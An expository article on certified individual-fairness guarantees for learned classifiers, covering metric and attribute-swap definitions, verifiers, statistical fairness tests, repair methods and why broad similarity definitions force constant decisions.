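# Certified individual-fairness guarantees for learned classifiers

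## What is individual fairness, and what would a certificate of it say?

Individual fairness requires a decision system to give similar outputs to people who are similar for the task at hand. Here the system is a classifier, a program that takes a description of a person and returns a label such as "approve" or "refuse", usually after learning from past cases. Suppose a bank uses one to screen loan applications, and two applicants have the same income, savings, job and repayment history, and differ only in that one is a woman and the other a man. If the classifier approves one and refuses the other, it treats two similar people differently, which is evidence of unfairness. A certificate of individual fairness is a proof that no such pair exists within a stated set of possible inputs, including those nobody has tried.

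### From the principle to a formula

The principle goes back to Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, who turned it into an inequality. Let D_X(x, x′) measure how different two people are for the task, with 0 meaning no relevant difference, and let D_Y measure how different two outputs are. A classifier h is fair if every pair of people satisfies

D_Y(h(x), h(x′)) ≤ D_X(x, x′).

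Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition, and fairness researchers often call it metric fairness. In the original version, the classifier draws its decision at random from the probabilities h(x), say 70% approve and 30% refuse. With two possible outcomes, the simplest choice of D_Y is the absolute difference between two applicants' approval probabilities. If a second applicant is at distance 0.05 from the first, the second applicant's chance of approval must be between 65% and 75%.

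Many classifiers satisfy the inequality. For example, a lender who approves everyone with probability one half satisfies it under any metric. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier that minimises the lender's expected loss among those that satisfy the inequality. They do not specify the metric. They expected a regulator to impose one or a civil rights organisation to propose one, in public, and they considered obtaining it one of the most challenging parts of their scheme.

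Work on neural networks mostly uses a version with two thresholds. *Individual Fairness Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Benussi, Patane and colleagues, 2022) uses a similarity threshold ε and a tolerance δ, and requires that the network's scores for any two people within ε of each other differ by at most δ. To check this, it is enough to find the largest score gap among all such pairs and compare it with δ.

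A simpler version needs no metric. Split the description of a person into permitted features x and protected attributes s, such as gender or race. Zhang and Sun (2025), in *Correct-By-Construction*, define a classifier f as individually fair over a domain if

f(x, s₁) = f(x, s₂) for every x and all values s₁, s₂.

Attribute-swap fairness requires that changing only the protected attribute s never changes the decision. It is a special case of metric fairness in which two people who differ only in s are at distance zero.

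Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give a toy example small enough to check by hand. A network makes hiring decisions from an interview score (1 to 5), gender (0 or 1) and years of experience (0 to 5), so there are 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs who differ only in gender. With a score of 5 and five years' experience, the woman and the man both get a positive answer. With a score of 1 and five years' experience both get a negative one, which is just as fair. With a score of 1 and three years' experience, the woman gets a positive answer and the man a negative one. That is a discriminatory pair, and a single one is enough to refute fairness for the whole domain. (The woman with three years' experience also does better than the woman with five and the same score. This is odd behaviour in a hiring system, but attribute-swap fairness has no bearing on it.)

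Exact equality in every permitted feature is a narrow definition of similarity. It excludes a man of 40 and a woman of 41 whose files are otherwise identical. *Fairify* (Biswas and Rajan, 2022) therefore also considers a relaxed form that tolerates small differences in permitted features, such as five years of age. *Learning Certified Individually Fair Representations* (Ruoss, Balunović and colleagues, 2020) uses the same kind of rule, under which two people are similar if all their categorical features except race agree and each numerical feature, such as income, differs by at most some amount α. The relaxed form is a stronger requirement because it applies to more pairs, so a model that satisfies it is also fair under attribute swaps, but the converse can fail.

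A person x's similarity set, S(x), contains every input that counts as similar to x. If similar inputs can differ only in gender, and gender has two recorded values, S(x) has two members. It has infinitely many once income can also vary by up to α, so checking them one at a time is impossible.

Group fairness is a separate family of requirements that compare averages across groups. Demographic parity, for example, requires equal rates of positive decisions. Kearns, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2019), in *Average Individual Fairness*, show that such averages may offer an individual little protection. In a society split evenly between men and women and between blue and green people, a classifier could jail all blue men and green women and no one else, and still have equal false positive rates for both sexes and both colours. Individual and group fairness can also conflict. Benítez-Peña, Kolic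 and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning*, explain that strict parity between groups may require treating similar people differently, while strict consistency between individuals can leave a gap between groups unchanged. Individual fairness is also not enough for justice, because a model that treats everybody equally badly satisfies it, as Ruoss and colleagues point out.

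### What a certificate has to name

To be provable, a claim that a classifier is fair has to specify the model's exact weights, because retraining produces a different function. It also has to define which individuals count as similar, since the same network can pass when only gender is changed and fail once ages may differ by five years. It has to state which inputs the proof covers and, if the proof relies on random sampling, the probability that the conclusion is wrong.

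FairProof is a system that issues certificates to individual clients while keeping the model secret. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026), each certificate states roughly that the model's output for the input x is y, and that a certain number is a lower bound on the fairness parameter at x. The certificate covers only one person and one decision, and the client receives it only once the system is in use, so it can't show anyone beforehand whether the model is fair to others.

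A certificate based on sampling has a small probability of being wrong. *Latent Space Smoothing for Individually Fair Representations* (Peychev, Ruoss and colleagues, 2021) certifies classifiers of face photographs in two sampling steps, with permitted failure probabilities of 1% and 0.1%, so each certificate holds with confidence of at least 98.9%. The paper also compares certificates with direct tests across 150 combinations of model, task, attribute and random seed. In eight of these combinations, exactly one of 312 photographs had a certificate but failed the test, a rate of about 0.3%, which is well within the permitted 1.1%. A proof without sampling, such as the ones Ruoss and colleagues compute for tabular data, has no such error probability.

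Certificates differ mainly in the set of inputs they cover. A local guarantee covers one person's similarity set, so every x′ in S(x) gets the same decision as x. A global guarantee covers every possible input, which in practice means every input within stated bounds. Biswas and Rajan, for example, limit weekly working hours to between 1 and 100 because the training data fall in that range. They also let a developer narrow the domain, say to applicants with at least a high-school education who work more than 50 hours a week in sales.

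A global guarantee implies a local one for each person in the domain, because the local statement is the global statement applied to that person. A local guarantee does not imply a global one. For example, the toy hiring network is locally fair to the woman with a score of 5 and five years' experience, but it is not globally fair because it violates the fairness condition at a score of 1 and three years' experience. Similarly, a bank with local certificates for all its past applicants still has no proof that its classifier is fair to the next one.

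Global guarantees, for their part, cover a great many people who will never apply. Wicker, Piratia and Weller (2023), in *Certification of Distributional Individual Fairness*, mention the three-year-old billionaire who wants a small business loan. They propose a distributional guarantee as a middle course. Start from the distribution of the people actually observed. Then consider every distribution within a distance γ of it, where the distance (the Wasserstein distance) measures how far one would have to shift probability to turn one distribution into the other. For each person x, let I(x) be the largest gap between the model's output for x and its output for anyone similar to x. The guarantee is that the average of I(x) stays at or below a stated tolerance, whichever of those nearby distributions the applicants come from. (Wicker and colleagues write δ for the similarity threshold and ε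 for the tolerance, the reverse of Benussi and colleagues. Anyone comparing figures across the two papers needs to swap the letters.)

Bounding only the average gap makes the guarantee considerably weaker. If 99 people have a gap of zero and one has a gap of 0.5, the mean gap is 0.005, which is within a tolerance of 0.01. A global bound implies a distributional bound of the same size, but a distributional bound doesn't guarantee that any particular person's gap is within that bound.

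### The parallel with robustness

Most models in this literature are feed-forward ReLU networks, which pass numbers through successive layers of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by learned weights, sums them and adds a constant. A ReLU unit outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the whole network is piecewise linear, meaning that it computes a linear function within each of many regions of the input space.

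Adversarial robustness means that small changes to an input don't change the classifier's label. Researchers began studying it because attackers can often flip a label with a change too small for a person to notice. Formally, a classifier f is robust at x with radius r if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ within distance r of x.

Local individual fairness has the same definition as robustness, except that "every x′ within distance r of x" becomes "every x′ in S(x)". Proving either property means showing that the network gives the same label to every input in an infinite set, so a method built for one can often prove the other. Wicker and colleagues, for instance, enclose the similarity set in a box and apply a standard robustness technique to the box. If every point in the box gets the same label, so does every point in the similarity set inside it.

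The parallel with robustness is looser for global fairness. A robustness proof fixes one input and varies the other, whereas in global fairness, as Benussi and colleagues stress, both inputs range over the whole domain. Enlarging the robustness radius to cover every input does not help because, as Kim and colleagues observe, the property would then require the same label for all inputs. A bank could not use such a classifier to choose between applicants, since it would approve all of them or none. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (2025) also concludes that verification methods for local robustness are insufficient for global fairness.

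Khedr and Shoukry (2022), in *CertiFair*, combine two copies of the network, give each copy one person's data, and add a final unit that outputs 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. This turns a question about pairs of inputs to the original network into a question about single inputs to the combined one, namely whether the final unit can ever output 1 when the two people are similar. General-purpose network verifiers can work on that question, though the combined network has twice as many inputs and units. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) also defines individual fairness verification as the search for a similar pair whose outcomes differ.

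### Proved, refuted or undecided

A verifier is a program that tries to determine whether a model satisfies a fairness property. It either proves that no discriminatory pair exists, finds one and so refutes the property, or stops without an answer because time ran out or its estimates were too rough.

The labels for these outcomes can be confusing. Biswas and Rajan have a solver look for a discriminatory pair, so "unsatisfiable" means that no such pair exists and "satisfiable" means that the model is unfair. Kim and colleagues reserve "falsified" for a region of inputs in which every person gets a different decision after the swap. A region with one discriminatory pair and a thousand fair ones is therefore "undecided" in their terms, although most other authors would call the property refuted there.

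A verifier is sound if it never certifies an unfair model, and complete if it always reaches a verdict given enough time. Without soundness, a certificate proves nothing. Completeness can require a lot of computation. Khedr and Shoukry describe their verifier as the first sound and complete one for global individual fairness, but they note that finding a discriminatory pair is in general NP-hard, so the running time of any known method can increase sharply as the network grows. Many verifiers give up completeness for speed. Khedr and Shoukry do this during training, when bounds have to be quick to compute, and *SMiLE* (2025) classes that part of their system as sound but incomplete.

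An incomplete verifier can fail to certify a fair model, even a tiny one. Suppose that a feature z can take any value from 0 to 1 within the similarity set, that the network computes 0.5 + ReLU(z) − ReLU(z), and that the bank approves a loan whenever the output is above zero. The two ReLU terms cancel, so the output is always 0.5 and every applicant gets a loan. Bound propagation, a common fast technique, computes a range for each unit that is sure to contain its value. Here, each ReLU term lies between 0 and 1. If the verifier keeps only these ranges and ignores the fact that both terms come from the same z, it computes an output range of −0.5 to 1.5. That range is correct but includes refusals, so the result is "undecided". Splitting the range of z into three equal parts and bounding each separately narrows the output range to about 0.17 to 0.83, which is entirely above zero, so the verifier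 can certify the model. In larger networks, thousands of such dependencies between terms are lost, and each additional split multiplies the computation.

A sound verifier's approval is therefore sufficient but not necessary for fairness, as Zhang and Sun put it. They cite a result from Biswas and Rajan's collection of 25 classifiers for three tasks, in which verification refuted 19, left 6 undecided and proved none fair. The 19 are certainly unfair on some inputs, while the other 6 may be fair or may discriminate between pairs of individuals that the search did not reach.

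Experimenters who apply local checks to a list of test cases usually report a percentage of one of two kinds. The empirical fairness rate is the share of tested people for whom the checks found no unfair change of decision. The certified rate is the share for whom the verifier proved fairness over the whole similarity set. The true share of fairly treated people lies between the two, apart from any error probability in the certificates. It cannot exceed the empirical rate, because any violation found is real. It is usually above the certified rate, because the verifier fails to prove fairness for some people who are treated fairly.

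Peychev and colleagues report both numbers for the same models. Their classifiers judge whether a person in a photograph is smiling, and a person's similarity set consists of versions of the photograph with gradually lighter or darker skin. For an ordinary model, testing the lightest and darkest versions found no change of label for 78.4% of people, but the certified rate was 0.6%. The true rate could be almost anywhere in between, and the experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from unfair decisions at intermediate skin tones and how much from a loose proof. For a model they trained with certification in mind, the two rates were 99.6% and 98.0%, at nearly the same accuracy (85.9% against 86.3%).

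## Why does a better fairness score not amount to a guarantee?

A fairness score summarises a finite number of checks. Suppose an auditor swaps the gender in 1,000 loan applicants' files and sees no decision change. This shows that there is no violation among these 1,000 pairs, but a larger set that includes them could still contain one. A certificate for the larger set would rule out violations in all of its pairs.

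How much a test leaves unchecked depends partly on the definition of similarity. If only the recorded gender may differ, running the classifier on both versions of a person's file gives the same guarantee as a local certificate for that person, so only other people remain unchecked. If income or working hours may vary too, the test leaves most of the similarity set unchecked even for the people it includes.

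### What a clean test does establish

A test without violations still carries information, and the amount is easy to work out. Let p be the share of people in the population whose decision would change if their gender did. A randomly chosen person passes the swap test with probability 1 − p, so n independently chosen people all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

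(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

Zhang and Sun test classifiers on 6,512 records from the Census Income dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. If none of these records shows a violation, the true violation rate is below about 0.046% with 95% confidence. Among a million similar people, that still allows for about 460 whose outcome depends on their gender. If the true rate were one in 10,000, a test of this size would find no violations slightly more than half the time. The smaller German Credit dataset has 200 test records, so a perfect score only shows that the rate is below about 1.5%. Lowering the bound to one in a million requires about three million tests without a violation, and no finite number of tests can lower it to zero.

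The calculation assumes that the test records are a random sample of the people the classifier will judge, and that nobody used them to choose the classifier. Suppose a developer trains 20 classifiers, each with a true violation rate of 0.046%, and tests each one on its own sample of 6,512 people. There is a 64% chance that at least one will show no violations in its test, and the developer may well pick that one.

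A fairness score can depend heavily on which inputs are tested. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, measured violations both among the records of each dataset and among 100,000 inputs drawn at random from the whole input space. For a network that predicts which bank clients will open a term deposit, the decision depended on age for 1.12% of the recorded clients but 6.67% of the random inputs. For a network that predicts reoffending, from the Compas dataset, violations were more common among the records (44.86%) than among the random inputs (10.94%). Many of the random inputs describe people who are unlikely to exist, so the dataset figure is usually more relevant to a bank or a court, but an auditor can't work out one figure from the other.

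A bound on the violation rate also doesn't limit how the violations are distributed. If self-employed widows over 70 make up 0.03% of applicants, a classifier could discriminate against all of them and stay below the 0.046% limit. About one in seven random samples of 6,512 people would include no such widows.

### How earlier methods scored

Zhang and Sun applied the swap test to three earlier methods with some form of guarantee, and to ordinary training, which aims only at accuracy. For each dataset, they held out a fifth of the records, changed the protected attribute in each one, and counted the people whose decision stayed the same. The table gives the resulting empirical fairness rates, in percent, for six of their nine settings.

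| Dataset and attribute | Ordinary training | Ruoss and colleagues | Benussi and colleagues | Wicker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 96.80 | 100.00 | 92.83 | 100.00 |
| Census, gender | 96.36 | 100.00 | 94.68 | 99.72 |
| German Credit, age | 88.50 | 100.00 | 83.50 | 100.00 |
| Compas, race | 90.11 | 100.00 | 95.71 | 100.00 |
| Health, gender | 64.10 | 99.10 | 96.61 | 100.00 |
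| Law School, gender | 25.60 | 51.10 | 98.62 | 90.36 |

LCIFR, the method of Ruoss and colleagues, reaches a fairness score of 99.10% on Health, a collection of medical claims. The test set has almost 43,700 people, and 393 of them would get a different prediction if their recorded gender changed. Those 393 cases prove that the classifier isn't fair. The test is also good evidence that the rate of such cases is between roughly 0.8% and 1.0% in the population the records came from.

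On Law School, where the task is to predict who will pass the bar exam, LCIFR's fairness score is only 51.10%, which leaves 2,191 people whose prediction depends on their gender. That score is still about twice the 25.60% from ordinary training. The two classifiers' accuracies are 84.40% and 84.41%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would not see the difference in fairness.

LCIFR trains a network to place similar people close together in an internal representation, then checks person by person whether fairness can be proved. A certificate for one applicant doesn't cover an applicant for whom the proof failed. On the Law School test set, at most 51.10% of people could have held a valid certificate against gender swaps, because the decision flipped for everyone else and a sound verifier can't certify them. Zhang and Sun don't report how many did. The repair method that Ma and colleagues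 propose also proves fairness only for certain people, in this case 100 chosen ones. In one Compas setting, where race and age could both vary, 3.68% of the dataset still had violations after the repair.

Benussi and colleagues' method has a different problem, since it controls the largest possible gap between two scores. Suppose the tolerance is 0.05 and the bank approves anyone who scores at least 0.50. A woman with 0.49 and an otherwise identical man with 0.51 are well within the tolerance, but she is refused and he isn't. A guarantee about scores can therefore be correct while decisions flip near the threshold. In three of the table's six settings, this method has a lower fairness score than ordinary training. Zhang and Sun suggest this is probably because the method doesn't directly optimise for unchanged decisions. Wicker and colleagues bound an average over a population, which also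 allows individual decisions to flip, as about 430 did on the Law School dataset.

A perfect fairness score doesn't show that a classifier is useful, because a classifier that gives everyone the same answer would also score 100%. Wicker and colleagues' method scores 100% on Compas and Health, but its accuracy is 55.37% and 68.93% respectively, compared with 72.53% and 80.70% for ordinary training.

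### Training improves fairness where it looks

Most methods for improving individual fairness work on examples. The simplest adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimises, for instance the average score gap between each person in the training data and a copy with the protected attribute changed. A large gap in one pair out of 10,000 barely changes this average, so training is unlikely to remove it if doing so would reduce accuracy.

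Data augmentation adds the changed copies to the training data with their original labels, so that the network learns to ignore the attribute on those records. Adversarial training starts from a person in the training data, moves step by step to similar inputs on which the network's loss (its penalty for a wrong or uncertain prediction) is higher, and then trains on those inputs. Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021) point out in *Statistical inference for individual fairness* that this search may miss the worst similar input, because the loss has many local peaks and developers stop after a few steps.

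Repair methods start from a finished network and a list of known violations. CARE identifies the neurons that contribute most to discrimination and searches for better parameters for them. GRFT adjusts the network to shrink the output gap within each known pair. Ma and colleagues observe that both methods depend on sampled pairs, so other members of the same similarity sets can still receive unfair decisions.

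CARE, GRFT and a simple flipping method, which fine-tunes the network on copies with the protected attribute changed, were tested using 100 repair cases in each of nine settings. On average, 9.22% of these cases had violations before repair and between 2.78% and 3.56% had them afterwards, depending on the method, so no method fixed even all the cases it was given. Across the full datasets, GRFT did best, reducing the average violation rate from 10.56% to 3.02%. Someone who wants fewer unfair decisions has good reason to use GRFT, although it lowered accuracy by an average of 3.32 percentage points.

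The gains can disappear under a slightly broader definition of similarity. When Ma and colleagues also allowed weekly working hours to differ by one, flipping raised the share of Census repair cases with gender violations from 3% to 6%. They suggest this happened because the flipped copies never vary the hours.

### Searching for the violations that remain

Fairness-testing tools search for discriminatory pairs, usually where the network is most likely to have them, rather than sampling at random. ADF and EIDIG, for example, follow the gradient of the network's loss towards the decision boundary, where a small change in the input is enough to change the prediction. NeuronFair works similarly but computes gradients only for neurons that react strongly to protected attributes. ExpGA evolves test inputs with a genetic algorithm, and LIMI tries to generate realistic test inputs.

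Ma and colleagues ran four of these tools on networks before and after repair and compared the number of violations each tool found. The tools disagreed on the German Credit network, with gender as the protected attribute. Repair with GRFT reduced the violation rate in the dataset from 2.60% to 0.20%. Yet ADF found 1.20 times as many violations in the repaired network as in the original, while NeuronFair found 5% as many. After repair by flipping, NeuronFair found 5.79 times as many as in the original.

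A search tool's count of violations depends on where the search starts and how it moves, so a ratio of 1.20 doesn't show that the network has 20% more violations overall. But every pair such a tool finds is a real violation. On average over 16 settings, the four tools still found between 37% and 63% as many violations after GRFT's repair as before it.

Retraining a classifier on the violations a tool finds doesn't reliably make it fair. In *Fairness Invariants*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2026) retrained Census networks on cases found by ExpGA and then searched again. The number of violations found fell from 26,647 to 15,687 in one network but rose from 20,481 to 24,652 in another.

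After retraining, a third network had an accuracy of 76%, about what a classifier gets by predicting a low income for everybody. Its F1 score was 0.00, so it correctly identified practically no high earners. A swap test on ordinary records would presumably find almost nothing wrong, since nearly everyone gets the same answer. ExpGA still found 12,311 violations, about half as many as before retraining.

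Finding no violations is weak evidence of fairness, even when the search is sophisticated. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* compares Fairify, the verifier by Biswas and Rajan, with a new tool, HyFair, on 20 networks. Only HyFair found violations in five of the networks, and only Fairify found them in two others, BM4 and BM7. The paper explains that Fairify's solver tends to return pairs that lie close together, while HyFair's returns pairs from different regions.

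The same paper describes BM4 and BM7 as certified fair, even though its results include violations that Fairify found in both. If both tools checked the same property, those violations refute the certificates, whereas a solver timeout would have left the question undecided.

### Clusters of violations and fairness invariants

A fairness rate counts each person as either fairly or unfairly treated, however large the difference in scores. *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* proposes a measure of severity. It holds a person's permitted features fixed, runs the network on K combinations of protected attributes, and divides the scores into bands 0.05 wide. The network is k-discriminant at that person if the scores fall into k separate bands. If k = 1, the protected attributes make little difference. Scores between 0 and 1 give 20 bands, so a k close to 20 means that race, sex and age alone can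 move the person almost anywhere on the scale.

HyFair looks for such cases by searching at random around a discriminatory pair from the solver. In one Census network with 90 combinations of protected attributes, it found 2,245 violations in an average run. The largest k was 19, and fewer than four violations reached it, so a random test would be very likely to miss the worst cases. After retraining guided by these findings, the search still found about 770 violations.

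Clusters help an auditor decide which violations to examine first. *Fairness Invariants* tries to describe where violations occur. In program verification, an invariant is a condition that provably holds every time a program reaches a given point. Akash and colleagues use the term for rules that separate regions where changing the protected attribute changes the decision from regions where it does not. Their tool, Remi, generates a counterpart for each person, labels the pair fair if the two decisions agree and unfair if they differ, and trains a decision tree to predict the label. Each branch that ends in mostly unfair pairs becomes a rule.

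Akash and colleagues give the example of a small hiring program that uses only years of experience and the rank of the applicant's college. Ethnicity affects college rank in the simulated population, so college rank is a proxy for ethnicity. Swapping ethnicity alone can't change a decision, because the program doesn't use it. When they adjusted college rank as well, the decision changed for 2,250 of 30,000 applicants. Remi produced 97 rules that covered 98% of them. One rule picks out applicants with about 12 to 15 years of experience and a college rank between 14.6 and 17.25. For these applicants, a shift of a few places in the ranking decides whether they get the job.

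The rules can serve as guardrails, with applicants who match one going to a human reviewer instead of getting an automatic decision. In the hiring example, this left 2 violations out of 2,250, but it also sent 2,670 applicants to review whom the program had treated fairly. The rules were less effective for neural networks. For 12 Census networks, they covered between 41% and 84% of the violations that ExpGA had found. These percentages don't count violations that ExpGA missed, and because Remi learns its rules from examples, there is no proof of fairness for inputs that match no rule.

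### The best case for statistical evidence

Defenders of testing can reply that nobody needs a guarantee for every possible input. Medicine relies on trials with known error rates, and a regulator could hold classifiers to the same standard. Three lines of work make this argument precise, and each provides a guarantee, though of a property weaker than fairness to every individual.

Maity and colleagues built a hypothesis test. For each person in an audit sample, the auditor runs the adversarial search described above for a fixed time, which leads to a similar input where the network does worse. The auditor then divides the loss at the new input by the loss at the original. The ratio is at least 1, and should be close to 1 if similar people fare alike. The hypothesis under test is that the average ratio in the population is at most δ, a tolerance that the auditor sets. Maity and colleagues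 base δ on the four-fifths rule in US employment law, which suggests a value of 5/4, or 1.25. If Sₙ is the average ratio in a sample of n people and Vₙ its standard deviation, the auditor declares the model unfair at the 5% level when

Sₙ − 1.645 · Vₙ/√n > δ.

Say the average is 1.30 and the standard deviation is 0.8. With 400 people, the left-hand side is 1.23 and the model passes, but with 1,600 people it is 1.27 and the model fails. The theorem holds for large samples. As n grows, the chance of failing a model whose average ratio is within the tolerance settles at 5% or less, and the chance of failing one whose average exceeds it approaches 100%. The theorem requires the loss to meet some smoothness conditions and the auditor to use data that played no part in building the model.

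The 5% limits how often the test rejects a fair model, so it mainly protects the model's owner. An applicant is more worried about an unfair model that passes. A test that never rejected any model would have a false rejection rate of zero, so Maity and colleagues go too far when they argue that a small rate makes it possible to certify that a model will behave fairly. The confidence interval they also derive gives better evidence of fairness. If its upper end is below δ, the average ratio probably is too.

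Even then, the conclusion is about an average. If 999 people have a ratio of 1 and one person has a ratio of 100, the average is about 1.10, well below 1.25. The ratio also depends on the search, and Maity and colleagues acknowledge that the test can detect only violations that the search can find. They accept this loss of power so that the test is practical to run and other auditors can reproduce its results.

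Rothblum and Yona (2018) relax metric fairness in the style of learning theory and, as Kearns and colleagues summarise the result, show that metric fairness measured on a sample carries over to people outside it. This kind of relaxation allows a small share α of pairs to break the inequality, and lets the other pairs exceed the permitted distance by a small slack. With enough data, a classifier that meets the condition on the sample will, with high probability, nearly meet it on new pairs from the same population. Unlike a test of one finished model, the bound holds for all the classifiers that the learner could have chosen, so a developer can use the sample to pick a fair classifier without invalidating the result.

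The condition allows a share α of pairs to violate it. Among 10,000 applicants there are about 50 million pairs, so an α of 1% permits half a million exceptions. Two people drawn at random are rarely similar, and if fewer than 1% of pairs are close under the metric, the classifier could treat every close pair unfairly and still satisfy the condition. A woman's exact male counterpart may not be in the population, in which case that comparison doesn't count towards α.

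Kearns and colleagues avoid needing a metric by considering many decisions about each person. For example, an internet user sees many targeted advertisements, and a pupil in New York applies to many schools. They define a person's individual error rate as the probability of a wrong decision, averaged over the tasks the person may face. The system satisfies (α, β)-average individual fairness if, for some common error rate γ, at most a share β of people have individual error rates that differ from γ by more than α. With γ = 10%, α = 2% and β = 5%, at least 95% of people face wrong decisions between 8% and 12% of the time.

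Their algorithm learns from a sample of people and a sample of tasks. If both samples are large enough, the guarantee extends with high probability to new people and new tasks from the same sources. The guarantee applies to individuals, whereas equal error rates for men and women apply only to groups, and it doesn't require anyone to decide who is similar to whom. However, it doesn't limit the error rate for the remaining 5% of people. The definition also allows a bank to give two identical applicants opposite answers, provided that their errors balance out on other tasks. Average individual fairness counts giving a man a loan he can't repay and wrongly refusing a woman one as equal errors.

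## Who counts as similar, and which definitions can a classifier satisfy at all?

How much a proof of individual fairness means depends on how it defines similarity. If two people count as similar only when they differ in a single attribute, a developer can satisfy the requirement by deleting that attribute's column from the data. As the definition broadens to cover more pairs of people, the only classifiers that satisfy it may be those that give everyone the same answer.

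### Leaving out the protected attribute

Take a loan classifier that receives an applicant's income, savings and repayment history but not their gender. Its decision is some function g(x) of the permitted features, so

f(x, woman) = g(x) = f(x, man) for every x.

This line proves attribute-swap fairness for every possible applicant, without a verifier or any probability of error. Any network that doesn't take gender as an input would have scored 100% in the gender settings of Zhang and Sun's swap test.

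If a classifier reads gender and still satisfies attribute-swap fairness over its whole domain, a bank using it could enter "woman" for every applicant and no decision would change. A global certificate of attribute-swap fairness therefore shows that the classifier makes the same decisions as one that never sees the attribute. A bank that wants only this property could retrain without the gender column instead of verifying the classifier, but an outside auditor can't retrain it and so has more use for the certificate.

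The proof does not cover proxies such as postcode. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, discusses redlining, in which lenders use an applicant's area of residence as a stand-in for race. A classifier that refuses everybody from a mostly black postcode passes the swap test, because the test compares a black applicant with a white applicant at the same address, and the classifier refuses both. If proxies are to be deleted as well, Eva asks how much correlation with a protected attribute is too much. There is no obvious answer, since income, occupation and length of employment can all carry some information about gender.

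Sometimes a model needs a protected attribute, such as gender, to treat people fairly. Eva's example is a pretrial risk score in a place where women reoffend much less often than men. Suppose equal numbers of men and women have a certain record, and 40% of those men and 20% of those women reoffend. A score that ignores gender will be about 30% for everyone with that record, which overstates the women's risk by half.

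*What's Fair about Individual Fairness?* (Fleisher, 2021) describes a university that adds points to black applicants' scores on the SAT, an American admissions test, because the test may be biased and these applicants have less access to preparation. A similarity metric that reflects this policy puts a white applicant with 1400 points close to a black applicant with 1250. A classifier that doesn't use race as an input can respect this metric only by treating 1250 and 1400 alike for all applicants. A classifier that uses race can respect the metric and still distinguish between white applicants with those two scores, but it then violates attribute-swap fairness. A university that wants to distinguish between those scores must therefore choose between the two definitions, and verification can't determine which is right.

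### Small steps add up

The relaxed definitions, which tolerate small differences in income or age, have a drastic consequence when they apply to a whole domain.

Imagine a bank that approves anyone with an income of at least $50,000. Two applicants count as similar if their files are otherwise identical and their incomes differ by at most $1,000. An applicant with $49,500 and one with $50,400 are similar, but the bank refuses one and approves the other. Moving the threshold only moves the problem. Start with an applicant who earns $20,000. Fairness requires the same decision at $21,000, therefore also at $22,000, and after 80 such steps at $100,000. In general, if each person in a chain x₀, x₁, …, xₙ is similar to the next, then

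f(x₀) = f(x₁) = … = f(xₙ).

If a chain of similar people can link any two people, a yes/no classifier that is fair everywhere must give everyone the same answer. A smaller tolerance only makes the chain longer. With a tolerance of $1 instead of $1,000, the chain from $20,000 to $100,000 has 80,000 steps instead of 80. Comparing only people of different genders doesn't help either, because the chain can alternate between men and women, for example from a man with $50,000 to a woman with $51,000 to a man with $52,000.

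The classifier can still use features that no step may change. Under the rule of Ruoss and colleagues, which fixes every categorical feature except race, a yes/no classifier that was fair on every possible input could use education or occupation, but not income or age. Ruoss and colleagues avoid this restriction because they certify one person at a time. Similarly, Ma and colleagues let weekly working hours differ by one, so a network that is fair on every possible input under their definition has to ignore hours.

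Chains of similar people can also run through categorical features. *Learning Antidote Data to Individual Unfairness* (2022) limits how many discrete features may differ between comparable people. If the limit is one, changing occupation, then marital status, then education leads to someone who differs from the first person in all three. The paper's fairness condition is a small gap between comparable people's predicted probabilities, so its method doesn't have to produce a constant classifier.

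*What's Individual about Individual Fairness?* (Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues, 2025) states the general result that if the inputs form a connected continuous region and the outputs are separate labels, only constant decision rules satisfy the Lipschitz condition. The condition requires |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L · d(x, x′) for a fixed number L. For two people on either side of a threshold, the left-hand side is 1, while the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as they get closer, whatever the value of L. The same problem exists in law. Fleisher cites Johnson and Jordan, who formalised the maxim that like cases deserve like treatment and found that it would forbid a minimum driving age.

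Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, extend the result to applicants who react to the rule. For example, suppose a bank requires a credit score of 600, and raising a score by more than 30 points would cost an applicant more than the loan is worth. Applicants with scores from 570 to 599 then raise them to 600 and get the loan, while an applicant with 569 doesn't try. The jump in loan decisions moves from 600 to 570, where there is now also a jump in costs, because the applicant with 570 pays for a 30-point improvement and the applicant with 569 pays nothing. Zuo and Khalili prove that a fixed threshold violates both kinds of fairness for any constant L, provided that changes in a person's features affect the score enough.

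### How to avoid the chain

A classifier that outputs probabilities can satisfy metric fairness without being constant. If the chance of approval rises evenly from 0 at an income of $30,000 to 1 at $70,000, a difference of $1,000 changes the chance by 2.5 percentage points, and 40 such steps lead from certain refusal to certain approval. Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon (2026) prove in *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* that metric fairness with constant L holds exactly when moving each person by at most a distance ρ never shifts anyone's output by more than Lρ. In the example, changing incomes by up to $2,000 never changes anyone's chance by more than five percentage points.

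The bank still has to turn the probability into a decision. If it approves everyone above 50%, it is using a fixed threshold again. If it holds a separate lottery for each person, two applicants with chances of 51% and 49% get opposite decisions about half the time. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, study a better procedure, which draws one random number r between 0 and 1 for all applicants and approves those whose probability is at least r. These two applicants then have only a 2% chance of getting different decisions, because r must fall between 0.49 and 0.51. The procedure preserves metric fairness perfectly on average over the draw. Once the bank has drawn r, though, r is an ordinary threshold, and applicants just above and just below it get opposite decisions.

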